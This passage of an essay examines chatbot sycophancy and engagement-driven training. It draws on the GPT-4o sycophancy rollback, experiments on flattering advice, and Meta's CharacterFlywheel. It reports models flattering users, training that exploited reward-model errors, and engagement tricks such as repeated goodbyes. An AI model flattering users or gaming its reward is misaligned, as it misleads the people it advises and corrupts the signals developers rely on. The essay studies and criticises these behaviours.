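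OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before launch. Its offline tests, which check the model's replies to prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. The small random group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI decided that users' positive reactions outweighed the testers' unease.

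The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on such measures even if it does so by flattering users, so the tests could not independently check the new reward. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the testers were judging the replies against OpenAI's standards rather than only reacting to advice about their own lives.

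On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the instructions that accompany every conversation, and on the Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned trials in which volunteers would give feedback before some releases. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI keeps these commitments.

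### What flattering advice does to users

The episode suggests that people like sycophancy, at least briefly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, and also measured how sycophancy affects people's judgement.

They first tested 11 language models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One set of questions was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design. The models sided with the author 51% of the time. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the models could give only a verdict on these posts and might have been more tactful or more critical in a full reply. On general advice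 questions, the comparison leaves out replies that took no explicit position, which were most of a typical model's replies. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the figures may not describe current models.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared flattering and critical replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

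| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Intention to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

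In every experiment, people rated flattery as better advice, and it made them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or change. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. The researchers had not planned this last analysis.

A friendlier tone didn't change how much flattery affected people's judgement. People trusted a flattering reply less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much, so labelling advice as machine-made is unlikely to protect them. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "honest", and users who don't recognise flattery have no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

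The experiments had no neutral condition. For the live chats, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Part of the difference in results may come from the second chatbot's harshness, and the results do not show how people would rate a tactful reply that considered both sides. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, which makes a neutral condition hard to design. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have had good reason to be.

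Participants also answered straight after reading the advice. The results support the first half of the birthday example, that most people prefer flattery when they first read it, but do not show that they would reject it a week later. Some of the harm also falls on other people. The sister who gets no apology is worse off even if the woman stays pleased with the advice for years.

### What companies say they optimise

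Some developers of companion and entertainment chatbots openly aim for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind the AI characters that users create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper gives improving engagement as the goal, and notes that Character.ai, Replika and similar products attract millions of users but their developers publish little about how the products work.

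Meta released eight versions of this model between its public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, and tested each for a week on randomly chosen users. Meta measured breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which is how much people used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight versions improved on their predecessors. The largest rises were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

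Both measures rose, so the results do not show the pattern that Kleinberg and colleagues treat as a warning sign, in which fewer people make longer visits. But a growing habit would also raise both measures, and a week is too short for most people to give up a companion they regret. The main response measures that Nie and colleagues list include length, positive sentiment, preachy tone and needless refusals, but none of them shows whether users are better off.

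The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared how engaging replies were. Nie and colleagues found users' own reactions too noisy for this purpose, but they used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would send another message within ten minutes to help select replies as training examples.

One version reduced depth by 2.9% and hardly changed breadth, even though the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, well above the usual 50 to 65%. On conversations from internal testing, its replies scored higher only 43.7% of the time. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. They caught this by comparing the reward with real engagement. To find out whether engagement had stopped tracking users'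 interests, they would have needed to compare engagement with some measure of benefit to users.

OpenAI describes its aims for ChatGPT very differently. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes that satisfied users will subscribe. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) states the point more firmly: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

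Even if this is entirely true, developers could still optimise for return visits, which sycophancy may also increase. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people who had been flattered were about 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions. That figure is for intentions rather than actual visits, but a retention target would reward this kind of effect.

The January statement also announced a plan to test advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for American adults on the free tier and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* later reported that the test had started and that free users could avoid advertisements by accepting a smaller daily allowance. Advertisers can pay for each view or each click, according to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to want more conversations, even if nobody trains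 the model to prolong them.

OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Critics doubt that such promises will last. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users could not trust a language model's accuracy if its developer trained it to earn advertising revenue. This worry about incentives is reasonable, but it is not evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT that way. Unlike X, OpenAI does not disclose in these statements the weights it uses, so outsiders have to rely on the company's word or test the finished product.

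### Replacing immediate approval

A developer could ask users to rate advice after a delay. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness as well as immediate liking. The woman who walked out of the dinner would know more after a week, including how her sister had reacted. But if she has had forty other conversations by then, the developer could learn little about this conversation from a general rating of the chatbot. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model for this reason. The developer would do better to remind her of the particular conversation and ask what she did and how it turned out.

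Delayed ratings correct for the user's mood at the time, but not for a lasting change in their beliefs. If the chatbot has convinced the woman that she was right, she may still approve of its advice a week later because she never apologised and so never found out how her sister would have responded. This can happen even when the user isn't impulsive. A feed can change people's opinions too, but a chatbot that gives advice directly shapes the judgement the user will later use to rate it.

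Informed third parties avoid this problem because the chatbot is not flattering them. OpenAI says it worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write criteria for judging long conversations. Such raters can notice when a reply leaves out the sister's point of view. But they too have heard only one side of the argument, and they apply their own norms, as the Reddit users in Cheng and colleagues' study did. They also help only if the developer asks them the right question. Meta's annotators were third parties, but Meta asked them to pick the more engaging reply.

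Task success is a good measure when anyone can check the result, such as whether a program runs or an appointment has been made for the right day. For personal advice, judging success again depends on knowing what the user wants. The woman may have wanted help deciding whether to apologise, or she may just have wanted to feel better, and these aims favour different replies. Her aim can't be inferred from the log, because a conversation that ends quickly may have solved her problem or annoyed her.

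Developers can also write down principles and train the model to follow them. This would let a company rule out flattery even when users reward it. But OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the April update was released. The principle had little effect because no launch test checked for violations.

Cheng and colleagues offer their sets of questions for such tests, but the Reddit set includes only posts whose writers were in the wrong, so a model that blamed everybody would get a perfect score. A developer who trained against this test could end up with a chatbot that tells people to apologise when they have done nothing wrong. A fair test would include equal numbers of cases where the user is right and wrong, and would count both wrongly blaming users and wrongly siding with them as errors.

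Measures of well-being come closest to what a developer ultimately wants to know, but effects are likely to be small, as they were when people gave up Facebook. A developer would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. A service with hundreds of millions of users could easily find them. But the experiment would produce only one average for each version of the chatbot, which is enough to decide whether to launch that version but doesn't show which of the model's replies should change.

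Of these substitutes, third-party ratings and tests of written principles can score individual replies, and could supply most of the reward. Users' ratings could have a small weight, or serve mainly to flag faults, since OpenAI reports that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Delayed questions and measures of well-being are better kept out of training and used to check whether a version that scores well has helped people.

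### Generating replies and asking questions

A feed can show only what somebody has made, so a trick that attracts attention spreads only as fast as creators adopt it. A chatbot writes its own replies, so training can produce such a trick and spread it to every conversation at once. Han and colleagues trained each version with reinforcement learning for one or two days, which was enough to produce the repeated goodbyes. Meta's characters can also send an unrequested picture when the model predicts that it will enrich the conversation, and Nie and colleagues say that generated images significantly increase engagement. A chatbot can also tailor its flattery to one woman's quarrel with her sister, which no existing post could do.

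This control also makes some errors easier to correct. OpenAI reduced the sycophancy within days by changing the chatbot's instructions and restoring an earlier model, whereas a platform that stops rewarding clickbait has to wait for creators to make something else.

A chatbot can also ask people what they want before it answers. It could ask the woman whether she wants comfort or an outside opinion, and give her either one honestly. Her answer would reflect how she feels while upset, so it might help to let her choose on a calmer day, for example by setting a standing instruction to challenge her when she describes an argument. She could still cancel the instruction during her next argument, unless changes took effect only the following day.

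Whether the chatbot asks such questions depends on the reward. Training on hearts roughly halved the number of follow-up questions in Han and colleagues' experiment. Rewarding further messages would probably increase the number, because a user who answers even a pointless question continues the conversation. Shirali's paper gives the related example of a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming them while their progress stalls. A developer who wants useful questions would have to judge them by whether the user's answer leads to better advice.
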